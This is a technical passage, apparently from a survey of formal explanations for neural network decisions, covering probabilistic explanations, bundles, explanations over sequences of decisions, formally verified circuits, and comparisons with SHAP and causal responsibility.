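When all features are 1, every minimal explanation contains $x_1$ and 250 others. If only $x_1$ is fixed and the other 999 features are random, the class still stays the same with a probability of at least 0.999999, because about half of the 999 will be 1 and only 250 have to be. An explanation that allows this small chance of a different class therefore needs only one feature instead of 251.

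However, a contrastive singleton no longer has to be in the explanation. If all features except $i$ are fixed and a random value of $i$ flips the decision with probability $p$, then $F \setminus \{i\}$ is $(1 - p)$-sufficient. In the example network, if each feature is independent and uniform between 0 and 1, feature $a$ flips the approval with probability 0.375. The set $\{b, c, d, e\}$ is therefore 0.625-sufficient, although it omits $a$, the only necessary feature.

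The singleton lemma can fail for higher values of $\delta$ too, because a smaller set may do better than $F \setminus \{i\}$. For example, suppose there are two binary features and all four inputs are equally likely. The input to explain is $(0, 0)$, and only $(0, 1)$ gets a different class.

| Features fixed | Inputs that remain | Probability of the same class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | all four | 3/4 |
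| feature 1 | $(0, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ | 1/2 |
| feature 2 | $(0, 0)$, $(1, 0)$ | 1 |
| both | $(0, 0)$ | 1 |

Fixing feature 1 lowers the probability from 3/4 to 1/2, because it excludes two inputs with the same class as the input being explained and keeps the one with a different class. Monotonicity therefore fails, since adding a feature to a $\delta$-sufficient set can make it no longer $\delta$-sufficient. For $\delta = 0.7$, the empty set is $\delta$-sufficient, even though changing feature 2 alone can flip the class.

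For any fixed threshold $\delta$ below 1, a $\delta$-sufficient set can omit a feature that every explanation contains. With 20 binary features, suppose that only one of the 1,048,576 possible inputs gets another class, and that it differs from the actual input only in feature $i$. Every explanation contains $i$, but the empty set keeps the class with a probability above 0.999999. The lower bound from singletons and pairs therefore does not apply to the size of $\delta$-sufficient sets.

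### Searching without monotonicity

Without monotonicity, a set may not be minimal even if no single feature can be removed from it. Suppose a classifier with three binary features outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and the input is $(0, 0, 0)$. For $\delta = 0.6$, a search that starts with all three features fixed cannot remove any of them, because removing any one lowers the probability of output 0 to 1/2. But removing all three gives a probability of 5/8, so the empty set qualifies.

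Even a single neuron can violate monotonicity. In an example by Subercaseaux and colleagues, the class is 1 when

$$5x_1 + x_2 - 3x_3 + 2x_4 - x_5 \ge 5,$$

and the input is $(1, 0, 0, 1, 1)$. Fixing $x_1$ alone keeps the class with probability 1/2, and fixing $x_2$ as well reduces this to 3/8. The actual value of $x_2$ is 0, which works against class 1, so a random value would be better on average. In the example network's approval, every feature is at its most favourable value, so fixing more features never lowers the probability.

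Sorting still works for a single neuron when its binary features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. A program can fix the features in order of how much they support the class and stop when the probability is high enough. Computing that probability exactly is hard, so Subercaseaux and colleagues estimate it by sampling and accept a threshold slightly different from the requested one. They argue that someone who wants an explanation to hold for 95 percent of loan applicants will hardly mind if it holds for 94.9997 percent.

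For other classifiers, the search is usually harder. Subercaseaux and colleagues report that no polynomial-time algorithm can find even a minimal $\delta$-sufficient set for decision trees unless P = NP. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for classifiers whose class never goes down when a feature goes up, provided that one can efficiently count the class 1 inputs that match a set of fixed values.

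The result also depends on the distribution. Assuming that features are independent would again include impossible applicants, so Wang and colleagues learn a model of how features occur together in the data. They then choose a small set of features that maximizes the classifier's average score instead of the probability that the class stays the same. The average is often easier to compute and gives a lower bound on that probability. For example, if the threshold for approval is 0.5 and scores cannot exceed 1, an average score of 0.9 means that the classifier approves more than 80 percent of matching applicants.

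### One decision or the average decision

Monotonicity returns when the probability is averaged over all decisions. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues define the *global* value of a set $E$ as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\Pr_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[N(z) = N(x) \;\big|\; z_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \in E\big]\Big].$$

Bassan and colleagues prove that, for any input distribution, adding a feature to $E$ never lowers the probability that two random inputs get the same class, given that they agree on $E$.

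In the example with two binary features, fixing feature 1 lowers the probability for $(0, 0)$ from 3/4 to 1/2. But it raises the probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for $(0, 1)$, and from 3/4 to 1 for the other two inputs. The average rises from 5/8 to 3/4.

The proof for two classes and a binary feature shows why the average cannot fall. If a random input that matches the fixed values gets class 1 with probability $q$, two such inputs get the same class with probability $q^2 + (1 - q)^2$. Fixing another feature splits these inputs into two groups. If the groups have shares $P_0$ and $P_1$ and class-1 probabilities $g_0$ and $g_1$, the average rises by

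$$2P_0P_1(g_1 - g_0)^2,$$

which is never negative.

Removing one feature at a time therefore finds a minimal set for the global value. For decision trees with independent features, this takes polynomial time, while the same task for a single decision is NP-hard. When the distribution comes from a dataset, finding a minimal set for the global value takes polynomial time for any classifier that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks.

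Bassan and colleagues also prove that a greedy algorithm approximates the smallest global sets to within a factor that depends on the dataset but not on the number of features. For a single decision of a neural network, they prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any bounded factor unless P = NP, even if the dataset contains only one input.

The approximation result assumes that the features in the dataset are independent, which is very restrictive. Independent features have to occur in every combination, so a dataset in which $k$ features vary must contain at least $2^k$ different inputs. In a dataset of a million inputs, at most 19 features could vary, few enough for a program to find the exact minimum by trying every set of them.

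The hardness proof for a single decision also departs from the definition. Its dataset contains only the all-zero input, and the input to explain has every feature at 1. The definition considers only inputs from the dataset that match the fixed features, so fixing even one feature leaves no inputs to consider. The proof instead keeps the fixed 1s and sets the remaining features to 0. The comparison for decision trees has neither problem, so it is the stronger evidence that averages are easier to explain than single decisions.

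Monotonicity also restores a simple test for necessity. If the global value of $F \setminus \{i\}$ is below $\delta$, every set that reaches $\delta$ contains $i$. In the example with two binary features, leaving out either feature gives a global value of 3/4, so both are necessary for any higher $\delta$. But these results describe the classifier's average behaviour, and for the input $(0, 0)$, fixing feature 2 alone guarantees the class.

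## Groups of features, sequences of decisions and internal components

The lemmas about contrastive singletons and pairs apply to any elements that we can fix or free, provided that fixing more of them never destroys a guarantee. This condition always holds when the elements are patches of an image or a robot's sensor readings at different moments, but it can fail when they are neurons inside a network.

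### Bundles of features

An explanation that lists 300 scattered pixels is hard to read. Bassan and Katz therefore also explain decisions with *bundles*, which are non-overlapping groups of features, such as image patches, that together make up the whole input. A *bundle explanation* is a set of bundles that guarantees the class when all their features are fixed, whatever allowed values the features in the other bundles take.

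A bundle works like a single feature whose value is a list of numbers, so both lemmas also apply to bundles. If one bundle can flip the decision alone, it belongs to every bundle explanation. If two bundles can flip it only together, every bundle explanation contains at least one of them.

A contrastive bundle, such as the three colour values of a pixel, shows less about individual features than a contrastive singleton does. Every ordinary explanation contains at least one feature from the bundle, but different explanations may contain different ones.

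Suppose we divide the features of the example network into the bundles $\{a, e\}$, $\{b, c\}$ and $\{d\}$. The sum is 8, and approval requires more than 5.5. Freeing $\{a, e\}$ lets the sum fall to 4, freeing $\{b, c\}$ lets it fall to 5, and freeing $\{d\}$ lets it fall only to 7. Every bundle explanation therefore contains the first two bundles. Fixing both guarantees a sum of at least 7, so they are the minimum bundle explanation.

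That explanation has four features, while the minimum explanation $\{a, b\}$ has two. It includes $e$ only because $e$ shares a bundle with $a$. The bundle $\{b, c\}$ is necessary even though neither $b$ nor $c$ is necessary individually, since $\{a, b\}$ omits $c$ and $\{a, c, d\}$ omits $b$.

Whether a bundle is necessary also depends on the grouping. With the bundles $\{a\}$, $\{b\}$, $\{c, e\}$ and $\{d\}$, only $\{a\}$ on its own can flip the approval, and $\{b\}$ and $\{c, e\}$ become a contrastive pair of bundles.

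### Two lower bounds from the same bundles

Let $S_B$ be the set of bundles that can flip the decision alone, and let $P_B$ be the set of pairs of other bundles that can flip it together. Bassan and Katz derive two lower bounds from these sets.

The first is a bound on the number of features in a bundle explanation. Such an explanation contains every bundle in $S_B$ and a vertex cover of the pairs in $P_B$, and each bundle $b$ brings in all its $|b|$ features. The number of features is therefore at least

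$$\sum_{b \in S_B} |b| + \tau_w(P_B),$$

where $\tau_w(P_B)$ is the smallest number of features in any vertex cover of the pairs. In the example with three bundles, this gives $2 + 2 = 4$, which is exact.

The second bound applies to ordinary explanations. Take any explanation $E$ and all the bundles that contain at least one of its features. Fixing these bundles fixes all of $E$ and perhaps more, so by monotonicity they form a bundle explanation. They must then include all of $S_B$ and a vertex cover of $P_B$. Since $E$ has at least one feature in each of them,

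$$|E| \ge |S_B| + \tau(P_B).$$

In the example, this bound is 2, which is also exact.

Searching inside the bundles can raise the second bound. For instance, a contrastive bundle that contains three contrastive singletons contributes 3 instead of 1. Contributions from different contrastive bundles can be added because the bundles share no features. The search can also skip pairs of features inside a bundle that is not contrastive, since no such pair can be contrastive.

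### Faster searches, larger explanations

Bassan and Katz repeated their experiments on MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothes, this time using bundles. They divided each image into patches with quickshift, an algorithm that groups similar neighbouring pixels. Both ratios in the table are the number of pixels in the explanation divided by a lower bound.

| | MNIST, bundles | MNIST, pixels | Fashion-MNIST, bundles | Fashion-MNIST, pixels |
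| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs that finished within an hour | 100% | 16% | 100% | 100% |
| Average time | 115.3 s | 3,264.5 s | 119.6 s | 140.8 s |
| Ratio to the bound for bundle explanations | 1.49 | – | 1.15 | – |
| Ratio to the bound for ordinary explanations | 5.13 | 1.61 | 1.62 | 1.23 |

Bundles of features save time because there are far fewer bundles than individual features. An image with 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs of pixels, but grouping the pixels into 50 patches leaves at most 1,225 pairs to test.

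The ratio of 5.13 has two possible causes. A patch enters the explanation whole even if only a few of its pixels are needed, which makes the explanation larger. Each contrastive patch also adds only one pixel to the lower bound, even if many of its pixels are necessary. The experiment does not show how much each cause contributes. (Bassan and Katz describe the change on MNIST as 352 percent, but that is the difference between 5.13 and 1.61. The ratio rose by about 219 percent.)

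The caption of their results table swaps the equation numbers of the two lower bounds, but the ratios appear to be in the right rows. The bound for bundle explanations counts every feature in a bundle, so it is at least as large as the bound that counts one feature per bundle. Its ratio should therefore be the smaller one, as it is for both datasets.

Bassan and Katz found the bundle explanations easier to understand, but they based this on sample images and did not test it with users.

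### Sequences of decisions

A network that steers a robot makes a new decision at every step, and each decision affects the network's next input. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) extended explanations to such sequences.

Suppose the system passes through the states $s_1, \dots, s_k$, and the network $N$ chooses the actions $a_1, \dots, a_k$. The system's transition rules determine which states can follow a given state and action. We write $T(x, a, y)$ if state $y$ can follow state $x$ after action $a$. An explanation consists of one set of features $E_i$ for each step, such that all states $u_1, \dots, u_k$ satisfy the following condition, where $u_{i,j}$ is the value of feature $j$ in state $u_i$:

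$$\big[\forall i < k:\ T(u_i, N(u_i), u_{i+1})\big] \;\text{ and }\; \big[\forall i,\ \forall j \in E_i:\ u_{i,j} = s_{i,j}\big] \;\Rightarrow\; \big[\forall i:\ N(u_i) = a_i\big].$$

In words, the actions stay the same in every sequence that obeys the transition rules and agrees with the actual states on the fixed features. Each element is now a feature at one step, the transition rules constrain the allowed inputs, and the list of actions replaces the class, so the hitting-set duality still holds.

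As an example, suppose the example network reviews a loan in two successive months. In the first month, all features are 1 and the sum is 8. In the second, $c$ and $d$ have fallen to 0 and the sum is 6. The network approves both times. Considered alone, the second approval has the contrastive singleton $\{b\}$, because $b = 0$ lowers the sum to 4. What this means for the whole sequence depends on the transition rules:

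- If any state can follow any other, $b$ can change in the second month alone. The element $b_2$, meaning $b$ in month 2, is then a contrastive singleton of the sequence. Bassan and colleagues call such a set *independent*.
- If $b$ has to keep its value from one month to the next, $b_2$ can change only together with $b_1$. Setting both to 0 leaves a sum of 6 in the first month and 4 in the second, so $\{b_1, b_2\}$ is a contrastive pair that spans two steps. The original set is then *dependent* on the earlier step.
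- If $b$ can never be below 0.8 after an approval, the sum in the second month is at least 5.6, and changing $b$ cannot flip the second approval. The original set is then *spurious*.

In the second case, explaining each month separately gives $\{a, b\}$ twice, or four elements in total. But fixing $b$ in the first month also fixes it in the second, so $\{a_1, b_1, a_2\}$ is enough. If the rules restrict only $b$, then $a_1$ and $a_2$ are contrastive singletons. Together with the contrastive pair $\{b_1, b_2\}$, they give a lower bound of 3 on the size of any explanation, so $\{a_1, b_1, a_2\}$ is minimum.

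The formula also accepts $\{a_1, a_2, b_2\}$, because the value of $b$ in the second month determines its value in the first. This explains the first approval partly by a value from the following month. Similarly, a robot's position after a move can determine which move it made, without reference to the network. Bassan and colleagues' faster search methods avoid such explanations because they check each action using only the states up to that step.

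### Building contrastive sets backwards

If only the states up to the first changed action count, a minimal contrastive set ends at the step where that action changes and includes at least one feature from every step between its first and its last. If it left one of the states in between unchanged, all the states before that one could return to their actual values without affecting anything later, so the earlier changes would be unnecessary.

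Bassan and colleagues use this fact in a search that works backwards from each step:

1. Find the contrastive sets of the step alone, ignoring the transition rules.
2. For each set, test whether it can still change the action when the previous state keeps its actual values. If it can, the set is independent and goes into the collection.
3. If it cannot, try freeing each possible set of features in the previous state as well. Each success gives a longer contrastive set, which then goes through the same test one step further back.
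4. If no set of features in the previous state helps, discard the set as spurious.

A minimum hitting set of all the contrastive sets is a minimum explanation. The search for these sets can take time exponential in the number of steps, but it stops going back as soon as a set no longer depends on earlier steps. It also skips any set that contains a contrastive set it has already found.

Bassan and colleagues tested the method on two navigation tasks. In GridWorld, an agent moves on a 10-by-10 grid and receives eight inputs: its own coordinates, those of its target, and four obstacle readings. TurtleBot is a robot with nine inputs, seven from distance sensors and two for the angle and distance to its target. When it turns 30 degrees, six of the seven sensor readings move to the neighbouring sensor, so the transition rules determine most of the next state.

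The tests used 931 GridWorld sequences of up to 14 steps and 647 TurtleBot sequences of up to 8 steps, with a time limit of three hours per step. The times and sizes below are averages over the sequences that each method solved.

| Search for a minimum explanation | GridWorld | TurtleBot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All steps in one large network | 29.8% solved, 405 s, size 14 | 27.1% solved, 2,228 s, size 6 |
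| Each step separately | 98.3% solved, 4 s, size 35 | 100% solved, 77 s, size 17 |
| Step by step, trying every explanation | 17.9% solved, 1,396 s, size 7 | 28.8% solved, 637 s, size 6 |
| Backward search with hitting sets | 99.7% solved, 39 s, size 7 | 96.8% solved, 267 s, size 5 |

Explaining each step separately was fastest, but it ignores the transition rules, so the combined explanation may not be the smallest possible. In GridWorld, it was on average five times as large as the one from the backward search, and for TurtleBot it was more than three times as large. In one GridWorld sequence of eight steps, 5 of the 64 elements were enough to guarantee every move. Four were inputs at the first step, and the fifth was a sensor reading at the sixth step.

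The average size of 14 in the first row is hard to reconcile with the 7 in the last. Two methods that find minimum explanations should find explanations of the same size for every sequence they both solve. If the minimum size averaged 14 for the sequences in the first row, it would have to average only about 4 for the other sequences to give an overall average of 7. But no explanation in the GridWorld results had fewer than 5 elements, so at least one of the two methods probably did not always find the minimum.

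When a minimal explanation is enough, a simpler search frees features one step at a time, in order, and keeps all later steps fixed, so each query needs only one copy of the network. In GridWorld, this search took about one second on average, compared with 304 seconds for a search that joined all the steps into one network.

Bassan and colleagues also tested two heuristic methods, LIME and SHAP, by letting each choose as many elements as the minimum explanation had. Between 2 and 23 percent of the chosen sets were explanations for a single step, and at most 2.1 percent were for two or more steps. The test is strict because a method that ranks one element wrongly can fail it, but it shows how rarely the top-ranked elements guarantee the decisions in a whole sequence.

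### Circuits inside a network

*Mechanistic interpretability* studies how a network computes its output internally. Researchers look for *circuits*, which are parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour without the other components. A component may be a neuron or, in an image network, a filter that detects one kind of pattern. Researchers test a circuit by *patching*, which means replacing the values of all components outside it, for example with zeros or averages.

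A circuit resembles an explanation in that keeping a component corresponds to fixing a feature, and patching a component corresponds to freeing a feature. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses this similarity to search for circuits with proofs.

Earlier methods usually tested circuits on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues require the circuit's output to stay within a tolerance $\delta$ of the full network's output for every input in a continuous region. To check this, they connect the network and a copy of the circuit to the same input and run a verification query to find any input where their outputs differ by more than $\delta$.

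In tests on four image networks, only 9.5 to 46.5 percent of the circuits found by sampling met this requirement. Circuits proved to meet it were slightly larger and took much longer to find. For an MNIST network with 34 neurons, they averaged 15.8 neurons instead of 12.6 and took about ten minutes to find instead of a third of a second.

A second test varied the replacement values instead of the circuit's input, taking them from runs of the full network on images close to the original. Of the MNIST circuits found with zero patching, 87 percent passed when each pixel of those images could differ by up to 0.005, but only about 1 percent passed when the limit was 0.05.

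### Blocking sets

The counterpart of a contrastive set is a *blocking set*, a set of components such that no circuit works without at least one of them. Every working circuit therefore shares a component with every blocking set. Hadad and colleagues use this to search for the smallest circuit:

1. Remove each component from the full network on its own, and record it as a blocking set if the rest no longer works.
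2. Compute a minimum hitting set of the recorded sets. If it is a working circuit, return it as the smallest one.
3. Otherwise, repeat both steps with sets of two components, then three, and so on up to a chosen limit. Skip any set that contains a recorded one.

Queries for sets of the same size can run in parallel. If the search reaches its limit without finding a working circuit, the size of the last hitting set is still meant to be a lower bound on the size of every working circuit. The lower bound from contrastive singletons and pairs uses the same idea, but the experiment here uses sets of up to three elements.

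However, the first step does not directly test the definition of a blocking set. It shows that the full network fails without a certain component, but a smaller circuit might still work without it.

### A component that breaks the whole but is not in every circuit

Hadad and colleagues illustrate different notions of a smallest circuit with a network that also shows this problem. It has two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six components:

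$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = 0.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The output is the XOR of all six components. Since $v_2$ cancels $v_3$ and $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, the output always equals $x_2$. Removing a component sets it to 0, and a circuit works if its output still always equals $x_2$.

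Removing $v_1$ breaks the network because the remaining components cancel out and the output is always 0. But the circuit $\{v_2, v_4\}$ works without $v_1$. Its output combines $x_1$ with $x_1 \oplus x_2$, so the two copies of $x_1$ cancel and leave $x_2$.

A component whose removal breaks the network is therefore not always in every working circuit.

The search for blocking sets would give a wrong result here. Removing any one of $v_1$ to $v_5$ breaks the network, so the first step would record five blocking sets with one component each. Their minimum hitting set is $\{v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5\}$, which works as a circuit, so the search would return it as the smallest one even though $\{v_1\}$ works alone.

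The true minimal blocking sets are $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ and $\{v_1, v_4, v_5\}$, so their minimum hitting set is $\{v_1\}$. A minimum hitting set of all true blocking sets is always a smallest working circuit. The proof is much the same as the one for contrastive sets and does not rely on monotonicity.

The search fails on this network because, as with probabilistic explanations, monotonicity does not hold. The circuit $\{v_2, v_4\}$ works, but adding $v_1$ makes the output 0. Removing one component at a time is also unreliable. The circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ stops working if we remove any one component, but removing both $v_2$ and $v_3$ leaves the working circuit $\{v_1\}$.

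The same thing can happen with ordinary neurons. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a network that computes $\max(0, x) - \max(0, x) + x$ for inputs from 0 to 1. The first two terms cancel, so the third is enough to produce the output, but removing only one of the first two changes it.

Input features do not have this problem because a free feature may still keep its actual value, so freeing more features only adds possibilities. But zero patching forces a component to take a new value, which may upset a balance between components.

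### Restoring monotonicity

Hadad and colleagues restore monotonicity by letting the removed components take many values, including their normal ones. Let $Z$ be the region of inputs on which the circuit has to work, and let $Z'$ be the region of inputs that supply the replacement values. A circuit $C$ works if

$$\forall z \in Z,\ \forall z' \in Z':\quad \big| f_C(z, z') - f(z) \big| \le \delta,$$

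where $f(z)$ is the full network's output, and $f_C(z, z')$ is the output when the components in $C$ run on $z$ and all others take the values they have on $z'$. Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity holds under two conditions:

- The region $Z'$ contains all of $Z$.
- If some components can take certain values on one input in $Z'$, and others can take certain values on another, then a single input in $Z'$ must produce both sets of values together.

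The proof assumes that every component in the circuit has the same value as in the full network. A component added to the circuit therefore takes its normal value on $z$. By the first condition, this was already one of its possible replacement values, and by the second, it can occur together with the replacement values of the other components. The smaller circuit therefore already handles every case that can arise with the larger one.

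The second condition is very hard to meet. In a layered network, the values in one layer determine those in the next, so first-layer values from one input usually cannot occur with second-layer values from another.

Hadad and colleagues tested the search on 50 images with the small MNIST network. The region $Z$ allowed each pixel to change by 0.01 and $Z'$ by 0.012, so the first condition held. But the network's 34 neurons lie in three successive layers, so the second condition almost certainly failed. The proof therefore does not show that the hitting sets in this experiment are lower bounds.

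The results are at least consistent with such bounds. When the search covered blocking sets of up to three neurons, which can take 6,579 queries per image, no circuit from the other searches was smaller than the hitting set for the same image. Some circuits from the one-at-a-time search were the same size as the hitting set, and some hitting sets were themselves working circuits. The search for blocking sets was the slowest of the three methods compared. The fastest, a binary search, found the largest circuits and guarantees only that each circuit has at least one component it doesn't work without.

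## How necessity differs from importance scores, causes and recipes for change

In the example network, feature $a$ is necessary because it belongs to every explanation of the approval. This is different from $a$ being the most important feature, $a$ having caused the approval, or a change to $a$ reversing it. A feature can have some of these properties without the others.

The network approves when $4a + 2b + c + d$ exceeds 5.5. In this input, every feature is 1. The minimal explanations are $\{a, b\}$ and $\{a, c, d\}$, and the minimal contrastive sets are $\{a\}$, $\{b, c\}$ and $\{b, d\}$.

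| Feature | In every explanation? | Share of minimal explanations | Shapley value for guaranteeing the approval | SHAP score for the weighted sum | Degree of responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $a$ | yes | 1 | 7/12 | 2 | 1 |
| $b$ | no | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| $c$ | no | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $d$ | no | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $e$ | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Scores built from explanations

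*Formal feature attribution* is the share of a decision's minimal explanations that contain a given feature. A feature scores 1 exactly when it is necessary and 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. Scores between 0 and 1 are crude. Features $b$ and $c$ both score 1/2, although $b$ alone can replace $c$ and $d$ together in an explanation.

The score is also hard to compute. Yu, Farr and colleagues (2023) show in *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* that it stays hard even given the full list of contrastive sets, and even if every set is a pair. The minimal explanations are then the minimal vertex covers of the graph of pairs, and counting those is #P-complete, which most researchers regard as harder than NP-complete.

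A small construction shows why the score is no easier than the count. Suppose a graph has $n$ minimal vertex covers. Add a point $s$ and join it to every other point. A minimal cover of the new graph either contains $s$ and one of the $n$ old covers, or omits $s$ and contains all the other points. The score of $s$ is therefore $n/(n+1)$, which reveals $n$. (The published proof uses two copies of the graph and miscounts their covers, but the result stands.)

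Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a game in which the players are features, and a set of features scores 1 if it is an explanation and 0 if it is not. When the features are fixed one at a time in a random order, the credit goes to the feature whose fixing first guarantees the decision. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

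Feature $e$ never gets the credit, so only the 24 orders of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ matter. Feature $b$ gets the credit if $a$ comes before it and $c$ and $d$ do not both come before it. The features before $b$ are $\{a\}$, $\{a, c\}$ or $\{a, d\}$, and each of these sets occurs in two orders, so $b$ gets $6/24 = 1/4$. Feature $c$ gets the credit only if $a$ and $d$ come before it and $b$ comes after it, which happens in two orders, so $c$ gets $2/24 = 1/12$. By symmetry, $d$ also gets $1/12$. Feature $a$ gets the credit in the remaining 14 orders, so its value is $14/24 = 7/12$.

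Necessary features always share the highest value in this game, because no set wins without them. But a feature's value alone isn't enough to tell whether it is necessary. For example, if three features vote, each gets 1/3 both when any two are enough to pass the vote, so none is necessary, and when all three are necessary.

### What SHAP measures

The popular tool SHAP estimates Shapley values for a different game, in which a set of features is worth the model's average output when those features keep their actual values and the others vary. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that the scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the average one. In a linear model, each score is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its mean.

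If the example's features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the weighted sum averages 4, and the scores 2, 1, 1/2 and 1/2 account for its rise to 8. These scores for the sum don't depend on the threshold, but necessity does. All four features are necessary with a threshold of 7.5, and none is with a threshold of 1.5.

A necessary feature can even score 0. In an example from Létoffé and colleagues, a model with two binary features outputs 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it outputs $-1/2$ if $x_2 = 0$ and $3/2$ if $x_2 = 1$. For the input $(1, 1)$, feature 1 scores 0, even though it alone guarantees the output and changing feature 2 alone has no effect.

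| Features fixed | Average output |
| --- | --- |
| none | 3/4 |
| feature 1 | 1 |
| feature 2 | 5/4 |
| both | 1 |

Fixing feature 1 before feature 2 raises the average by 1/4, but fixing it after feature 2 lowers the average by 1/4. SHAP averages over both orders, so feature 1 gets a score of 0. Feature 2 gets 1/4, although it is irrelevant.

This problem arises partly from doing arithmetic on output values. If we replaced the output with 1 for "same as the actual output" and 0 for anything else, feature 1 would get 1/2 and feature 2 would get 0. But this fix doesn't work in general. It fails for the earlier classifier, which outputs 1 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, $x_1$ and $x_4$ are both 1, or $x_3$ and $x_4$ are both 1. For the input $(0, 1, 0, 0)$, the minimal explanations are $\{1, 3\}$ and $\{1, 4\}$. If all inputs are equally likely, the SHAP scores of features 1 to 4 are $-3/8$,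 $1/12$, $-1/12$ and $-1/8$. The irrelevant feature 2 gets as large a score as the relevant feature 3, with the opposite sign.

The SHAP score for $x_2$ reflects that class 1 is more likely on average when $x_2 = 1$, because $x_1 = 1$ is then enough to produce it. A minimal explanation, however, lists only features that help to guarantee class 0.

Such disagreements also occur outside invented examples. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) computed exact scores for two published decision trees, assuming that all inputs were equally likely. Some irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than some relevant one for 151 of 768 inputs to a tree for medical diagnosis and 82 of 486 inputs to a tree that judges whether fruit is ripe. On five decision diagrams, the share of such inputs ranged from 11.5 to 33.3 percent.

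For one patient, there were two minimal explanations: age with vomiting, and age with the type of area where the patient lived. The absence of small skin spots was irrelevant, but its SHAP score of $-0.143$ was larger in magnitude than the scores for vomiting and area, which were 0.045 each. Age, the one necessary feature, had the highest score, at 0.357. The counts above concern relevance, so they don't show how often SHAP ranks a necessary feature too low.

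Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence of SHAP based on its "demonstrated effectiveness", its role in discoveries across science and business, and the original paper's more than 34,000 citations. They reply that popularity cannot show that a method is rigorous, and they want the main conclusions drawn with SHAP to be reassessed.

A better defence is that SHAP was never meant to identify guarantees. The critics call a set of scores misleading unless all the irrelevant features, and no others, get 0. SHAP measures average influence, so there is no reason to expect it to pass that test. Their objection is strongest when someone takes a SHAP score to show what a particular decision depends on. The critics also don't reject Shapley values as such. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) argue that redefining the scores removes the flaws, and the game based on explanations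 is one way to do so.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on eleven datasets, measuring agreement between the top five features on a scale from 0 to 1. Average agreement was 0.84 for a decision tree on the iris flower data, 0.37 for logistic regression on the adult census data, and 0.00 for a convolutional network on MNIST digits. They report "essentially no correlation", which fits the MNIST result but not the high agreement on the iris data. Their program also checked guarantees only against sampled inputs, so a set of features could pass because the sample contained no counterexample.

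### But-for causes and responsibility

An event is a *but-for cause* of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. A contrastive singleton fits this definition if "without it" means "with some suitable other value". The approval would not have happened with $a = 0$, but would have with $a = 0.9$.

But-for causes run out quickly when features back each other up. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, no single vote was decisive. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, therefore grade causes. Let $k$ be the smallest number of other things that have to change before the outcome, while still the same, depends on the event alone. The event's *degree of responsibility* is then

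$$\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

In an 11–0 vote, five other voters must switch before one vote becomes decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each voter on the winning side has a degree of 1.

For input features, a contrastive singleton has a degree of 1, because nothing else has to change first. Each member of a contrastive pair has a degree of 1/2, because neither can flip the decision alone, but once one has changed to its value in the witness, changing the other can flip it. By the same argument, a feature in a minimal contrastive set of size $k$ has a degree of at least $1/k$.

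The degree can be higher than that, because the other features may take intermediate values. Suppose a network approves when $4a + c$ exceeds 3.5, and both features are 1. Fixing $a$ alone guarantees approval, so $c$ is irrelevant, meaning that it belongs to no minimal explanation. But if $a$ falls to 0.8, the sum is 4.2 and the network still approves. Lowering $c$ to 0 then reverses the decision, so $c$ has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

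Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes responsibility as a "degree of necessity" and reports an experiment in which this model predicted people's judgements better than the simple but-for test.

Causal models can also describe how an outcome came about, which contrastive sets cannot. In an example that Chockler and Halpern use, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and either rock would have broken it. If we record only who threw, the two throws form a contrastive pair. If a more detailed model also records that Suzy's rock hit first, her throw is the only cause. Contrastive sets of input features depend only on which class the network assigns to each input, so they leave out the order of events inside the network.

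### Sufficient and necessary parts of an image

In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) rank pixels by their estimated responsibility for an image classifier's decision. They then replace pixels with a fixed masking value to see whether the class changes.

They call a minimal set of pixels *sufficient* if the class stays the same when the program masks everything else, and *necessary* if masking it changes the class. Such a necessary set is a contrastive set, and its members need not be necessary features. If masking means setting a feature to 0, the necessary sets in the example are $\{a\}$, $\{b, c\}$ and $\{b, d\}$, but none of $b$, $c$ and $d$ belongs to every explanation.

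In the example, the sufficient sets are the minimal explanations because 0 is the worst value for every feature. This does not always hold for image classifiers. In one photo of a ladybird, a small set of pixels was enough for the right class when the rest was masked, but revealing a few more pixels changed the class to "eft", a young newt. A set that is sufficient under one masking therefore may not guarantee the same class under another.

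Kelly and Chockler prove that sufficient sets become ordinary minimal explanations if they have to suffice for every possible value of the other pixels. Such sets share a pixel with every necessary set, as the hitting-set rule requires. Sets tested with a single masking value are guaranteed to share a pixel with every necessary set only in monotonic classifiers.

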